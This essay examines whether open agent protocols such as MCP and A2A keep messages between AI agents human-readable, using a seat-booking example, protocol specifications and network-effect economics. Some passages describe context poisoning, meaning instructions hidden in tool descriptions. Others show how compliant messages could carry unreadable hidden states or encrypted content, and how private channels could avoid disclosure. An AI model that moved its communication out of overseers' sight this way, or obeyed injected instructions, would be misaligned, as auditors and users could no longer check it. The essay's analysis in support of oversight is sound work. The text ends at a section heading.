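# Do interoperability protocols keep communication between AI systems readable?

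## What makes a message between AI systems readable?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, often by calling tools or other agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish agents, which act directly on the world (for instance on a flight-booking website), from chatbots, which interact only with their users. Many companies now build agents, and one company's agents increasingly have to deal with another's. They mostly do so through open protocols, which are published rules for how two systems find each other, format messages and report results. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to one another.

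Messages sent through interoperability protocols are mostly plain text and labelled data, which a person can read. They may not stay readable, because more efficient channels exist that people cannot read. One hope is that the need for systems from different companies to work together will keep the messages readable without a law requiring it.

### One request in five forms

Suppose a traveller tells her assistant, which one company built, to get her an aisle seat. The assistant sends a request to an agent that the airline runs. In English the request might be:

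> Please reserve seat 14C on flight 150.

The assistant could send the same content as a JSON document. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), describes JSON as a text-based format that does not depend on any one programming language.

```
{"action":"reserve","flight":150,"row":14,"seat":"C"}
```

The labels follow a schema, a published description of the fields a message may contain and what each one means. In the airline's schema, for example, "flight" would take a whole number and "reserve" would be one of the permitted actions.

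A binary encoding packs the same fields into fewer bytes. Protocol Buffers, a format that Google developed, works by numbering the fields. Let the schema number them from 1 to 4 in the order above and give the action "reserve" the code 1. The request then takes ten bytes, against 53 for the JSON. In the usual base-16 notation they are:

```
08 01 10 96 01 18 0e 22 01 43
```

Anyone can decode these bytes with the rules in Protocol Buffers' *Encoding*. Each field starts with a tag, which is the field's number times eight plus a code for the type of data (0 for whole numbers, 2 for text). The third byte, 10, is hexadecimal for 16, so it marks field 2, a whole number. The next two bytes, 96 01, hold that number. The top bit of each byte shows whether another byte follows. Removing those bits and putting the remaining groups of seven in reverse order gives 128 + 16 + 4 + 2 = 150. Near the end,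 22 marks field 4, a text field; 01 is its length, and 43 is the letter C.

The ten bytes can be decoded without guesswork, but they don't contain the words "flight" or "reserve". A person without the schema learns that field 1 holds 1, field 2 holds 150, field 3 holds 14 and field 4 holds "C", but would have to guess what the fields mean. Some binary formats keep the labels. CBOR, which the IETF standardised in *Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)* (2020), bases its data model on JSON's and needs no schema, according to the format's home page, *CBOR*. A CBOR version of the request would be longer than ten bytes, but any standard CBOR decoder could turn it back into labelled fields.

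The fourth form is a block of numbers copied from inside the assistant's model. It might begin like this (the values are invented):

```
[0.021, -1.187, 0.442, 0.093, -0.318, ...]
```

These are hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token, or piece of text, at one layer inside a language model. Each list commonly has 4,096 numbers or more. If the English sentence is ten tokens long, lists of that size add up to at least 40,960 numbers for one layer.

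In the fifth form the assistant encrypts the request so that only one vendor's systems can open it:

```
{"author":"assistant","recipient":"airline_agent","encrypted_content":"enc_..."}
```

This only works if the airline's agent runs on the same vendor's service, or if that vendor opens the message on the airline's behalf.

### Readable, decodable or neither

A message is readable if a competent person can understand it using only the message itself and, at most, a public schema. It is decodable if a public rule converts it exactly into readable form.

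| Form of the request | What a person needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence | The language | Readable |
| JSON document | At most the public schema | Readable |
| Binary encoding | The public schema and a decoding program | Decodable |
| Hidden-state block | No exact public rule exists | Neither |
| Encrypted blob | The vendor's key | Neither |

The binary message counts as decodable because the airline's schema is public. If the schema were private, an outsider could get four values from the ten bytes but not their meanings, and the same message would no longer count as decodable.

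Encrypted blobs and hidden states are unreadable for different reasons. An encrypted blob may contain ordinary language, which anyone with the key can read. A hidden-state block is made of numbers, and no key turns them into text. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods for passing hidden states between agents, Liu (2026) describes them as opaque vectors that people need auxiliary tools to interpret. These tools may recover part of the content, but even the company that built the model can't use them to convert it exactly.

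Encrypted messages between agents are already in commercial use. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a service in which one agent splits a job among subagents. One item the service returns to a customer's application "carries an encrypted message from one agent to another". The sample in the documentation is a valid JSON document with a legible author and recipient, but its content field holds only an encrypted string. A common format therefore guarantees very little about whether a person can read the content. OpenAI's instructions to its subagents describe incoming messages as a short header followed by text, which suggests that the content is plain language once the service decrypts it.

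Other encrypted items carry a model's state from one request to the next. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an item that condenses an earlier conversation and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of a Gemini model's internal reasoning, which the customer's software has to return on later turns. In both cases, the customer stores encrypted data it cannot read and sends it back to the vendor that made it, so neither is an example of communication between different vendors' agents.

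### Why readability matters

If the traveller boards and finds herself in 41C, a readable exchange lets her, an engineer at the airline or an official handling her complaint check whether her assistant asked for the wrong row or the airline's agent changed it, even if they built neither system. Liu notes that a text trace between agents also serves as an audit log and a debugging surface. If the agents had exchanged a block of hidden states, the traveller would have to rely on the vendors' account of what was asked. Software developers have already encountered a milder version of this problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's coding tool began encrypting the tasks that a main agent hands to its subagents. Developers found an unreadable string in their session history in place of the task description, and one filed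 a bug report asking for a readable copy on the user's own machine. OpenAI had confirmed the change without explaining it.

A readable message shows what one agent asked of another, but not necessarily why. The essay *What is neuralese?* discusses a related worry, that models will come to reason in streams of numbers instead of writing out intermediate steps in English, as they do now. A model that reasoned this way could still send the airline a message in flawless English.

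### Why text costs more than numbers

Text is convenient for people, so the reason to abandon it must lie in how language models work. A model takes in text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list based on the tokens that came before, and the resulting list is the token's hidden state at that layer.

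Each layer computes two more lists for each token, a key and a value, so that later tokens can draw on it. The model uses the key to work out how relevant the token is to each later token, and the value holds the content that later tokens take from it. Keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of computing them again.

The assistant writes its request one token at a time. The model converts its latest hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, picks one token, and feeds that token back in as input for the next pass. It cannot compute the tenth token before it has picked the ninth, because the ninth is part of the input. A ten-token sentence therefore takes about ten passes through the whole stack of layers.

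The airline's model receives only the sentence. It has no access to the assistant's hidden states or cache, so it has to build its own by running the sentence through its own layers before it can begin a reply. It can process all the sentence's tokens in parallel. Liu calls the sender's phase decode and the receiver's phase prefill, and estimates that the round trip takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as generating the message. The real figure depends on the length of the context, the hardware arrangement and how much of a cache the receiver can reuse. The sender's phase usually takes longer than the receiver's because it cannot run in parallel.

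Text also leaves things out. Perhaps 14D scored almost as well as 14C inside the assistant's model, but a message that says only "14C" omits the near-tie. According to Liu, a single token from a vocabulary of *V* entries can convey at most log₂ *V* bits, or about 15 to 17 for present vocabularies, while one hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the hidden state's advantage, because much of what it holds may be irrelevant to choosing a seat. The assistant can also use a few more tokens to add useful information, such as "14D would also do", and Liu notes that a message of many tokens can encode more.

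Latent communication skips the text and passes the model's internal numbers directly. If the assistant sent its KV cache, and the airline's model could use it, that model could continue as though it had processed the same context itself. That context might include the traveller's whole conversation with her assistant, and nobody could check what had been sent just by reading it. Experimenters have measured savings from this kind of exchange, so there is a real incentive to use it.

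### The claim as a chain

The argument that interoperability will keep messages readable has four links:

1. Agents from different vendors must work together.
2. They therefore need a shared format.
3. The shared format will be readable.
4. The savings from unreadable channels will not outweigh the benefits of sharing it.

Each link can fail while the others hold.

Agents from different vendors may communicate with one another less than the argument assumes. Chan and colleagues point out that a business can use communication protocols to manage its own agents, much as its employees use an office chat service, and that this is easier to arrange than agreement between organisations. If most messages pass between agents that one company built and runs, the need to interoperate does not apply to those messages. OpenAI's encrypted messages to subagents are an example of such internal communication.

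Agents from different vendors need some common ground to communicate. Chan and colleagues say that two parties can communicate only if they use the same protocol. Each new user makes the protocol more valuable to everyone else on it, which economists call a network effect. Yet a dominant company can gain from staying incompatible, because incompatibility shuts out competitors. Chan and colleagues compare this to restaurants being unable to carry their Yelp profile over to Google. Companies could also do without a common format and write an adapter, a piece of translating code, for each pair of systems.

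The step from "shared" to "readable" is logically the weakest. Two machines can work together if both can process the same bytes, as with the ten-byte seat request, whether or not a person can read them. The reason to expect readable messages depends on how language models happen to work: they learned from human writing, and text is the one input that every developer's models accept. Liu's survey lists interoperability across organisations among the circumstances in which natural language is the better choice. This is a judgement about design and isn't based on a study of what companies choose.

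Liu expects latent communication to be the better choice when four conditions all hold: the agents are tightly coupled, the user does not need to see the message, the two models share an internal representation or can be aligned to one, and delay is a limiting factor. The seat request meets at most the second condition. The airline and the assistant's maker are separate businesses with separate models, and a traveller can wait a second or two for a seat. All four conditions could easily hold inside a single company's product.

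A shared format would also be hard to replace once it had spread. Chan and colleagues observe that a company leaving a common protocol loses traffic immediately and gains from the move only when enough others follow. That alone could keep a readable standard in use despite a somewhat more efficient rival, but it would equally protect an unreadable standard that spread first.

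## What do today's open agent protocols make readable?

The argument's third link, that a shared format will be readable, can be checked because the two main protocols have public specifications. Suppose the airline in the seat example supports MCP for tools and A2A for other agents.

### How an agent calls a tool through MCP

In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client uses them on behalf of a language model. Here the airline runs the server, and the client is part of the traveller's assistant. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention in which one program calls a named method in another by sending it a JSON document. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the current rules, in the version of the specification dated 28 July 2026.

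The client first sends a request with the method `tools/list`, and the server replies with a list of its tools. One entry might be:

```
{
  "name": "reserve_seat",
  "description": "Reserve a seat for a passenger who has a booking. C and D are aisle seats.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "flight": {"type": "integer"},
      "row": {"type": "integer"},
      "seat": {"type": "string", "description": "Seat letter, A to F"}
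    },
    "required": ["flight", "row", "seat"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The specification recommends names of at most 128 characters, using only unaccented letters, digits and three punctuation marks. Both `reserve_seat` and `x7` meet this recommendation, so a name need not be descriptive. The description explains in plain language what the tool does. The input schema gives each argument's name and type in JSON Schema, a public notation for describing JSON documents.

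The client gives the entry to the model together with the traveller's request. If the model chooses the tool, the client sends a call:

```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"reserve_seat",
           "arguments":{"flight":150,"row":14,"seat":"C"}}}
```

The server makes the reservation and returns a result with the same id:

```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,
 "result":{"resultType":"complete",
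           "content":[{"type":"text","text":"Seat 14C on flight 150 is reserved."}],
           "isError":false}}
```

The client then passes the text to the model. A server can also return structured content, which may be any JSON value. If the tool publishes an output schema, the value has to match it. For older clients, the specification recommends repeating the JSON in a text block.

Errors can be in plain language too. If the model's call specified row 140, the server could reply "Flight 150 has rows 1 to 45" and mark the result as an error. The specification recommends that clients show such errors to the model so it can correct its arguments and try again.

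The snippet of the call omits the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, which every request must now include. Until July 2026, a client and server exchanged these details once, at the start of a session, so someone reading a later message needed that exchange to interpret it fully. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the change mainly as a way to spread requests across many machines. The same release put the method and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, the lines that precede the body of a web request. A company's gateway can therefore allow or block calls to `reserve_seat` without reading the body.

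### Why the descriptions are in ordinary language

When ordinary software uses another company's service, a programmer has usually read the documentation and written code to match. In MCP the model does the reading, and the specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning a model can find and call them by itself based on the context and the user's request.

The assistant's model has probably never encountered this airline's tool, and the schema's types show only that a seat is a string. The model can still connect "get me an aisle seat" with "C and D are aisle seats" because it learned English from human writing.

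Companies could replace the descriptions with numeric codes if they all agreed on the codes in advance, but each new kind of tool would then need a new agreement. A2A depends on ordinary language for the same reason. An agent advertises its abilities as "skills", which have no formal meaning in the protocol, as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a developers' guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website. A skill consists of names, tags and examples, so a company needs either a model or a routing table it writes itself to match a task to an agent. Before A2A, developers had to write custom code for every new pairing of agents built on different frameworks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

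Ordinary language matters most when a model first encounters a tool. After that, the arguments only have to fit the schema. The airline could call them `p1`, `p2` and `p3` and explain them in the description, and a capable model would probably still fill them in correctly. But a person reading the call later would need the tool list to interpret the three values. The specification allows that list to change, so an investigator would need the version from the day of the call.

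A description is also only the tool owner's account, and it may be false or malicious. Because it goes into the model's context, an attacker can hide instructions in it. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks has described this attack on A2A agents as "context poisoning". A person who reads the poisoned description may spot the problem, which would be much harder if the description were a block of numbers.

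MCP also recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, and that the client show the user the arguments before sending them. This safeguard works only if the user can understand the arguments. The traveller could make an informed decision about "row 14, seat C" but not about `p2: 14`.

### How one agent gives work to another through A2A

A tool usually performs one defined operation, but an agent can take on a looser request, ask questions and work for hours, so A2A needs more structure than MCP. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines Agent Cards, messages, tasks and artifacts to provide it.

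An Agent Card is a JSON document in which an agent's owner describes what the agent does and how to reach it. Part of the airline's card might be:

```
{
  "name": "Airline seat agent",
  "description": "Reserves and changes seats for passengers who have a booking.",
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "seat-change",
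    "name": "Seat reservation",
    "description": "Finds and reserves a seat that fits the passenger's wishes.",
    "tags": ["seats", "booking"],
    "examples": ["Move me to an aisle seat near the front."]
  }]
}
```

A complete card also gives the agent's version, its address and the transports it supports. It must describe the agent and each of its skills. The input and output modes are media types, the standard labels for kinds of file and data, such as `text/plain` or `image/png`.

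The assistant reads the card and sends a message:

```
{"message":{"messageId":"m-1","role":"ROLE_USER",
            "parts":[{"text":"Please reserve seat 14C on flight 150."}]}}
```

`ROLE_USER` marks any message from the client to the server, so the "user" here is the assistant, though a human reader could take it to mean the traveller.

The airline's agent can answer a simple request with a message. For anything longer, it creates a task, which has an identifier and a state. A task may be submitted, working, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, or waiting for more input or authorisation. If someone else has taken seat 14C, the agent can set the state to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and ask in an attached message whether 15C would do. The assistant replies using the same task identifier, and the work continues.

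The specification recommends returning the outcome as an artifact, separate from the conversation. The finished task might be:

```
{"task":{"id":"t-88","contextId":"c-5",
         "status":{"state":"TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
         "artifacts":[{"artifactId":"a-1","name":"Seat confirmation",
                       "parts":[{"data":{"flight":150,"row":14,"seat":"C"}}]}]}}
```

Together, the request and the artifact would help to settle a dispute over the seat.

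But these records may be incomplete. A task has a history field for the messages exchanged, but the agent running the task decides which messages to keep there. Messages sent before the task existed may not appear, and a client that loses its connection may miss status updates. The assistant's maker can keep its own log, but an investigator who has only the airline's task history can't assume it's complete.

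### What stays inside the agent

A2A is designed so that agents don't have to show how they reach their answers. One of the specification's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The airline's agent can refuse seat 14C without disclosing whether it checked a seat map, a loyalty scheme or a rule about families with children. Its owner doesn't have to disclose which model the agent uses or what instructions that model received.

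The agent may also pass part of the job to other agents or tools, and the assistant sees none of those messages unless the airline reveals them. Ghumare says developers complain about this gap. A single request can go through A2A to an agent that then calls several MCP servers, and each layer keeps separate records. The A2A layer is easier to follow because its task identifiers link related messages.

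Opaque execution also helps keep messages readable. Neither agent needs access to the other's internal state, so two companies can cooperate using only text and labelled data.

MCP servers can also hide information. Since the July 2026 release, a server that has to remember something between calls issues a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The project's announcement presents this as an improvement on session state hidden in the transport, because the model can see the handle. A person reading the log can also see it, but a handle such as `hold_7f3a` doesn't show the details of the reservation it stands for. The specification advises servers to use opaque handles because handles with a visible structure are easier to guess.

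A server that needs more information during a call can also send the client a string called `requestState`, which the client returns with its answer. The sample in the specification begins `eyJsb2NhdGlvbiI6Ik5ldyBZb3JrIn0`, which decodes to `{"location":"New York"}` using base64, a public method of writing bytes as letters and digits. A different server could encrypt the string, and the client could return it just as easily.

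### Binary transport and the move to Protocol Buffers

Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Protocol, from May 2025, required JSON-RPC for every request and response. Version 1.0 officially supports three transports, called "bindings" in the specification. Two of them carry JSON, and the third is gRPC, a system for calls between programs that normally sends Protocol Buffers in binary form.

Version 1.0 also made `a2a.proto`, a schema file for the binary format Protocol Buffers, the single authoritative definition of every message. The standard JSON form is derived from this file by fixed rules called ProtoJSON, which Ghumare describes as the protocol's canonical serialization. JSON therefore remains the reference form for written messages.

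The change makes little difference to someone reading the JSON. Before version 1.0, a piece of text in a message carried a label for its type:

```
{"kind":"text","text":"Please reserve seat 14C on flight 150."}
```

In version 1.0 the field's own name indicates the type:

```
{"text":"Please reserve seat 14C on flight 150."}
```

State names became longer, so "working" is now `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. Engineers may see both styles in their logs for a while. The project's JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. The toolkits include a mode for communicating with older agents.

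The binary form is harder to read, but an outsider can decode it because `a2a.proto` is public. Some of it is legible even without decoding, because Protocol Buffers stores text as ordinary character codes. The sentence asking for seat 14C would appear intact among the bytes, although numbers would replace labels such as "role" and "parts". Labels inside a structured seat request, such as "flight" and "row", would also stay readable. The airline invented them, so A2A's public definition has no numbers for them, and the message has to include them as text along with their values.

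Defining the formats together may also make it easier to abandon JSON. The specification requires the bindings to be functionally equivalent, so a company can switch from JSON to binary without changing the content of its agents' messages. Ghumare advises using gRPC, the binary option, when the agents run inside one cluster (a group of machines that work together). He recommends JSON sent through plain web requests for debugging and notes that JSON-RPC works with the most clients. Following this advice would keep binary messages mostly inside companies, but it is one developer's view and not a measurement of traffic.

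Some messages are still in JSON even when an agent uses gRPC. A client can ask for updates on a long task to be sent to its own web address, and the specification requires those updates to be in JSON whichever binding the agent supports.

Companies can also write their own bindings. The field that names a binding accepts any string, and a custom binding must represent the same data as the official ones. If two companies kept a custom binding's rules private, only they could convert their messages back to JSON.

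### What companies can put in a message

A2A messages and artifacts consist of parts, each containing exactly one of four kinds of content. Google Cloud's *Part* documents the same four kinds for Google's service.

| Part | What it holds | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | A string of characters | The content, if the sender wrote it in a human language |
| `data` | Any JSON value | The labels and values, if the labels are meaningful |
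| `url` | A link to a file | The link, and the file if it is still available |
| `raw` | The bytes of a file | Whatever the file format allows |

Even a text part does not have to contain language, because the specification requires only a string. The encrypted content that OpenAI's agents send one another is a string, so a company could put such content in a text part and still follow the format.

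Raw parts are useful for ordinary files, such as a photograph of a damaged suitcase or a PDF boarding pass, and appear as base64 in JSON. Any part can have a media type, and the specification gives examples without limiting senders to a fixed list. MCP also allows images and audio in base64.

Two parties can agree on further rules through an extension. An agent's owner declares one in the Agent Card with an identifier and can mark it as required, in which case clients that don't support it can't use the agent in the normal way:

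```
{"extensions":[{"uri":"urn:example:cabin-map:v1",
                "description":"Adds a cabin layout to each seat offer.",
                "required":true}]}
```

According to Google's *A2A Extensions*, anyone can define and publish an extension. AP2's *A2A extension*, for instance, recommends that merchants' agents require its payment extension. The A2A Protocol forbids extensions from adding fields to the core data structures or removing required ones, but an extension can define what goes into A2A's free-form metadata fields, which accept any JSON value. When an agent declares an extension, outsiders can see that special rules apply, but they can interpret the additional data only if whoever defined the extension has published its meaning.

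### Could a compliant message carry hidden states?

Suppose the assistant's maker and the airline decided to exchange hidden states through A2A. The assistant could send this part, with an invented media type and most of the content cut off:

```
{"raw":"PKwAvD8B...","mediaType":"application/x-hidden-states"}
```

The part has exactly one kind of content, as the specification requires, and its media type is a string. The airline would have to set up its agent to accept that type, or the agent would return an error.

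The principle of opaque execution does not rule out the message. The specification uses "MUST NOT" for absolute prohibitions, and the principle doesn't include that wording. It frees agents from having to share their internal states but doesn't forbid them to do so. Human readability is not one of the protocol's six stated goals, although its guiding principles mention tracing and monitoring.

A compliant A2A message can therefore carry hidden states. The companies could send them as a `data` part, since a list of numbers is valid JSON. An extension could specify which model and layer the numbers came from, and the airline could require that extension.

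The message would be large. For ten tokens, one layer of the size in the earlier example comes to 40,960 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 81,920 bytes, or about 109,000 characters in base64, compared with 38 for the English sentence. The gRPC binding would avoid the base64 expansion because it can send the bytes as they are.

Outsiders might at least learn that such a channel existed. If the airline invited hidden states from any client, it would normally list the media type in its public Agent Card. Two companies with a private arrangement could avoid this disclosure, because A2A lets an agent show a fuller card, with additional skills, only to clients that have proved their identity. The sender could also use a generic media type that reveals only that the content is bytes.

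MCP permits the same thing but makes it more awkward. A tool's schema can specify a list of numbers or a base64 string as input, and its structured result can be a list of numbers. But the model normally writes the arguments one token at a time and cannot copy out its own hidden states that way, so the client's software would have to extract them from the model and attach them to the call. If the numbers came back in a result, the client would also have to feed them directly into the model's layers, because passing them on as text would turn each one into several tokens.

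None of this shows that the airline's model could use the numbers. That depends on how similar the two models are, which neither protocol addresses.

### Who controls the specifications

The rules that make messages readable could change, so it matters who can change them. Google started A2A and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. According to *Agentic AI Foundation*, A2A moved into the foundation of that name on 17 August 2026. That foundation operates under the Linux Foundation's direction and also hosts MCP. By April 2026, more than 150 organisations supported A2A, according to *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026).

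Shared governance makes it harder for one company to replace the readable parts of either protocol. Ghumare notes that A2A's maintainers debate breaking changes in technical meetings with published proceedings. MCP features now remain available for at least twelve months after they are deprecated. Companies that rely on the present formats would therefore have time to object to a change in the core of either protocol. But both specifications already allow private extensions and raw bytes, so two companies could agree to use either without giving others a chance to object.

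## Why would rival vendors settle on readable messages?

The open protocols allow two companies to exchange raw bytes or private codes, so whether their messages stay readable depends on what the companies gain from each choice. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1980s in markets such as telephones, computers and modems. They have found good reasons for rivals to share a format, but none of those reasons requires people to be able to read the format.

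### Why companies share a format

A telephone becomes more useful to its owner as more people get one. Katz and Shapiro (1985) modelled markets with this property in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. In their model, the most a customer will pay for a product is its value on its own plus the extra value of belonging to its network of users. Each new user increases that extra value, but by less than the one before. The network includes both companies' customers if their products work together, and only one company's customers otherwise.

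A small network can gain more from compatibility than a large one. In a hypothetical example, one agent network connects 80 companies, a rival connects 20, and membership is worth the square root of the number of connected companies, in dollars. Membership of the large network is then worth $8.94 to each company, and membership of the small one $4.47. If the networks connect, both are worth $10. The small network's owner can then offer each company $5.53 more than before, while the large network's owner can offer only $1.06 more and loses its $4.47 lead over its rival.

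Katz and Shapiro reach the same conclusion more generally. Companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit the market as a whole, while those with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, sometimes even when it leaves society worse off. Expectations strengthen the large company's position, because customers will pay more for a product they expect to dominate, and it then does dominate.

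A start-up with an unknown agent therefore has much to gain from A2A, while the maker of the most popular assistant has less. Yet the Linux Foundation (2026) names Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce among A2A's supporters. Declaring support takes little effort, and the list doesn't show how many messages these companies send through A2A.

The large companies may also lose little by supporting it. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, observe that companies like to standardise what complements their own technology while keeping room to differ where they have a technical advantage. A company whose advantage lies in its model can standardise the request for seat 14C and keep the model private. A2A's principle of opaque execution fits this strategy.

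### Forty-five links or ten

A shared format also saves engineering work. If each pair of *n* systems builds its own link, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. With a common format, each system needs only one link, to the format.

| Systems | Private links between pairs | Links to a common format |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

Two companies on their own are better off with a private link. But connecting ten systems takes 10 links with a common format and 45 without one, and an eleventh system would need one new link instead of ten. The designers of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard that Google created for purchases by agents, make a similar argument. They expect that without a common protocol, merchants would face high costs to build and maintain many separate connections. The first version of AP2 relied on lists of approved agents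 that each company would maintain by hand, and its designers considered even this less work than custom development for every connection.

Maintenance can widen the difference. A link that passes hidden states depends on the internal numbers of two particular models, and training a new model changes those numbers, so each release can break every private link to that model. If ten companies each release three models a year, and each model has nine private links, engineers may have to make up to 270 repairs a year. With a common format they would have to make at most 30, and often none, because a new model can usually still write the same JSON.

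The count assumes that every system has to communicate with every other, which is rarely true. Two assistants that deal with eight airlines need 16 private links, not 45, if the airlines' agents don't need to communicate with one another. The saving from a common format then falls from 35 links to six.

A common format may not remove all the work of connecting each pair of systems either. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found that most standardise how messages are delivered and laid out but do little to ensure that agents interpret them the same way. In one example, an agent receives the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". The message can follow every rule of the format without specifying which Springfield the customer wants. A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask, but the agent has to notice the ambiguity first. Yuan and colleagues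 find that developers often deal with such problems in prompts and wrapper code written for one application. This brings back some of the work that the common format was supposed to remove.

### When a private channel pays

An average over all pairs can hide one pair with enormous traffic. For that pair, a private channel pays over a given period when

*N* × *s* > *B* + *R* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of messages, *s* the saving per message, *B* the cost of building the channel, *R* the number of model releases at either end, and *u* the cost of repairing the channel after each release.

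The following figures are invented and cover one year. Hidden states save $0.002 per message compared with text. The channel costs $200,000 to build. Each company releases three models a year, so *R* is 6, and each repair costs $50,000. The right-hand side is $500,000, so the channel saves money only if the two companies exchange more than 250 million messages a year, or about 685,000 a day. An assistant that sends the airline 10 million messages a year would save $20,000, so nobody would build the channel.

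The threshold would fall to 25 million messages if both costs fell by nine-tenths, which might happen if AI systems wrote and repaired the adapters themselves. It would rise to 400 million if each company released six models a year instead of three. The inequality therefore predicts private channels where traffic is heavy and models change slowly, or where one company controls both ends of the channel and can schedule the releases together.

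A vendor can also raise the repair cost on purpose. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, studied converters, which are devices or programs that make one technology partly compatible with another. They found that the only supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. A model developer is the only supplier of its model's hidden states, and it could change their layout often or refuse to document it. An airline that used a private channel would then depend on the developer to keep it working, which is a reason to prefer a format that no single vendor controls.

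Farrell and Saloner also found that converters can make market outcomes worse, although a market without them is often inefficient too. A converter lets a company adopt the technology it prefers and still reach some users of the competing one, so the company has less reason to join a common standard. Good adapters between agents could similarly leave the industry with several formats, some of them unreadable.

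Companies might also abandon text together, since a better common format would spare them the cost of private channels. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, examined whether the benefits of a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this does not happen when all the companies have the same preferences and know it, because the first company can switch knowing that the others will follow. If the companies are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for the others, and the industry may keep a standard that every company would prefer to leave.

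Economists disagree about how strong this inertia is. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some regard as an inferior layout that survived because everyone had learned it. Farrell and Simcoe report that Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence for this account and argued that markets usually adopt the best technology when the benefits exceed the cost of switching. They also argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. For instance, the maker of a popular assistant could pay the first few airlines to adopt a compact format. If the critics are right, inertia will keep vendors using text only while the savings from switching are fairly small.

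### A common format need not be readable

None of this reasoning depends on people reading the messages. Ten systems need ten links to a common format whether that format is English, a binary encoding or, if different models can share one, an agreed arrangement of hidden states. Plenty of common formats in the history of communications are ones that nobody reads. Farrell and Simcoe describe how two incompatible technologies for 56K modems competed until the industry adopted a compromise containing elements of both. Customers' modems could then work together, but a person listening to one heard only noise.

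A small game also shows that the need to work together does not determine which format companies choose. Farrell and Simcoe describe two players who each prefer a different technology but would rather match than use different ones. Suppose the assistant's maker prefers text and the airline prefers a compact code. Each earns 11 if both use its favourite, 10 if both use the other's favourite, and 4 if it uses its own favourite alone. The game has two stable outcomes, both using text or both using the code, because in either case neither company gains by switching alone.

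The argument for readable messages therefore needs further premises that favour text in particular.

One reason is that separately trained models already have human language in common. Katz and Shapiro include the costs of designing a compatible product and negotiating a standard in the cost of compatibility. Text keeps both low because every developer's model can already use it. Companies that wanted a new compact code would have to design it, agree on it and train their models to use it, and the first to finish could not use it with other companies' models until they caught up. This gives text a large advantage in getting established, but not a permanent one. Models also share abilities that most people lack. Many can read base64, for example, so a format that suits every model need not suit a human reader.

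Another premise is that neither company can inspect the other's model, so the airline doesn't know whether the assistant has misunderstood the traveller or been taken over by an attacker. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, and therefore treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. A cautious airline would check a request before its own model acted on it. With labelled fields, a few lines of ordinary code can confirm that row 14 exists and that the price is right. A block of hidden states has no fields that code could compare with the seat map. Distrust between companies is therefore a good reason to avoid hidden states but not binary encodings, since code can check a Protocol Buffers message just as easily once it has decoded it.

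The remaining premise is that people at both companies have to find faults and settle disputes. Its effect on the break-even calculation is different from that of building costs, because every additional message can go wrong. Let *d* be the average amount per message that readable text saves in investigating errors. The condition becomes

*N* × (*s* − *d*) > *B* + *R* × *u*

Suppose one message in 10,000 leads to a dispute, and a readable record makes each dispute $25 cheaper to settle. Then *d* is $0.0025, which is more than the $0.002 that hidden states save. The left-hand side is negative, so the private channel never pays for itself, however much traffic it carries. If only one message in 100,000 leads to a dispute, *d* falls to $0.00025, and the channel pays for itself after about 286 million messages. These figures are also invented, but they show that heavy traffic can recover the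 cost of building a channel only if hidden states save more per message than readability does. They also suggest that vendors will have less reason to keep using text as agents make fewer mistakes and cause fewer disputes.

If the companies exchanged hidden states and kept a text copy for disputes, the sender would still have to generate the text, which is the slow step that hidden states were meant to avoid. The copy would also be weak evidence, since nobody could confirm that it matched the numbers the other model received.

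An engineer can investigate a fault in a binary message with a decoding program, so even on this premise, messages do not always have to be sent as text. Words are needed where a customer, an engineer or an official has to understand what happened. Four existing standards give some idea of how much of a message that covers.

### Readable standards that few companies used

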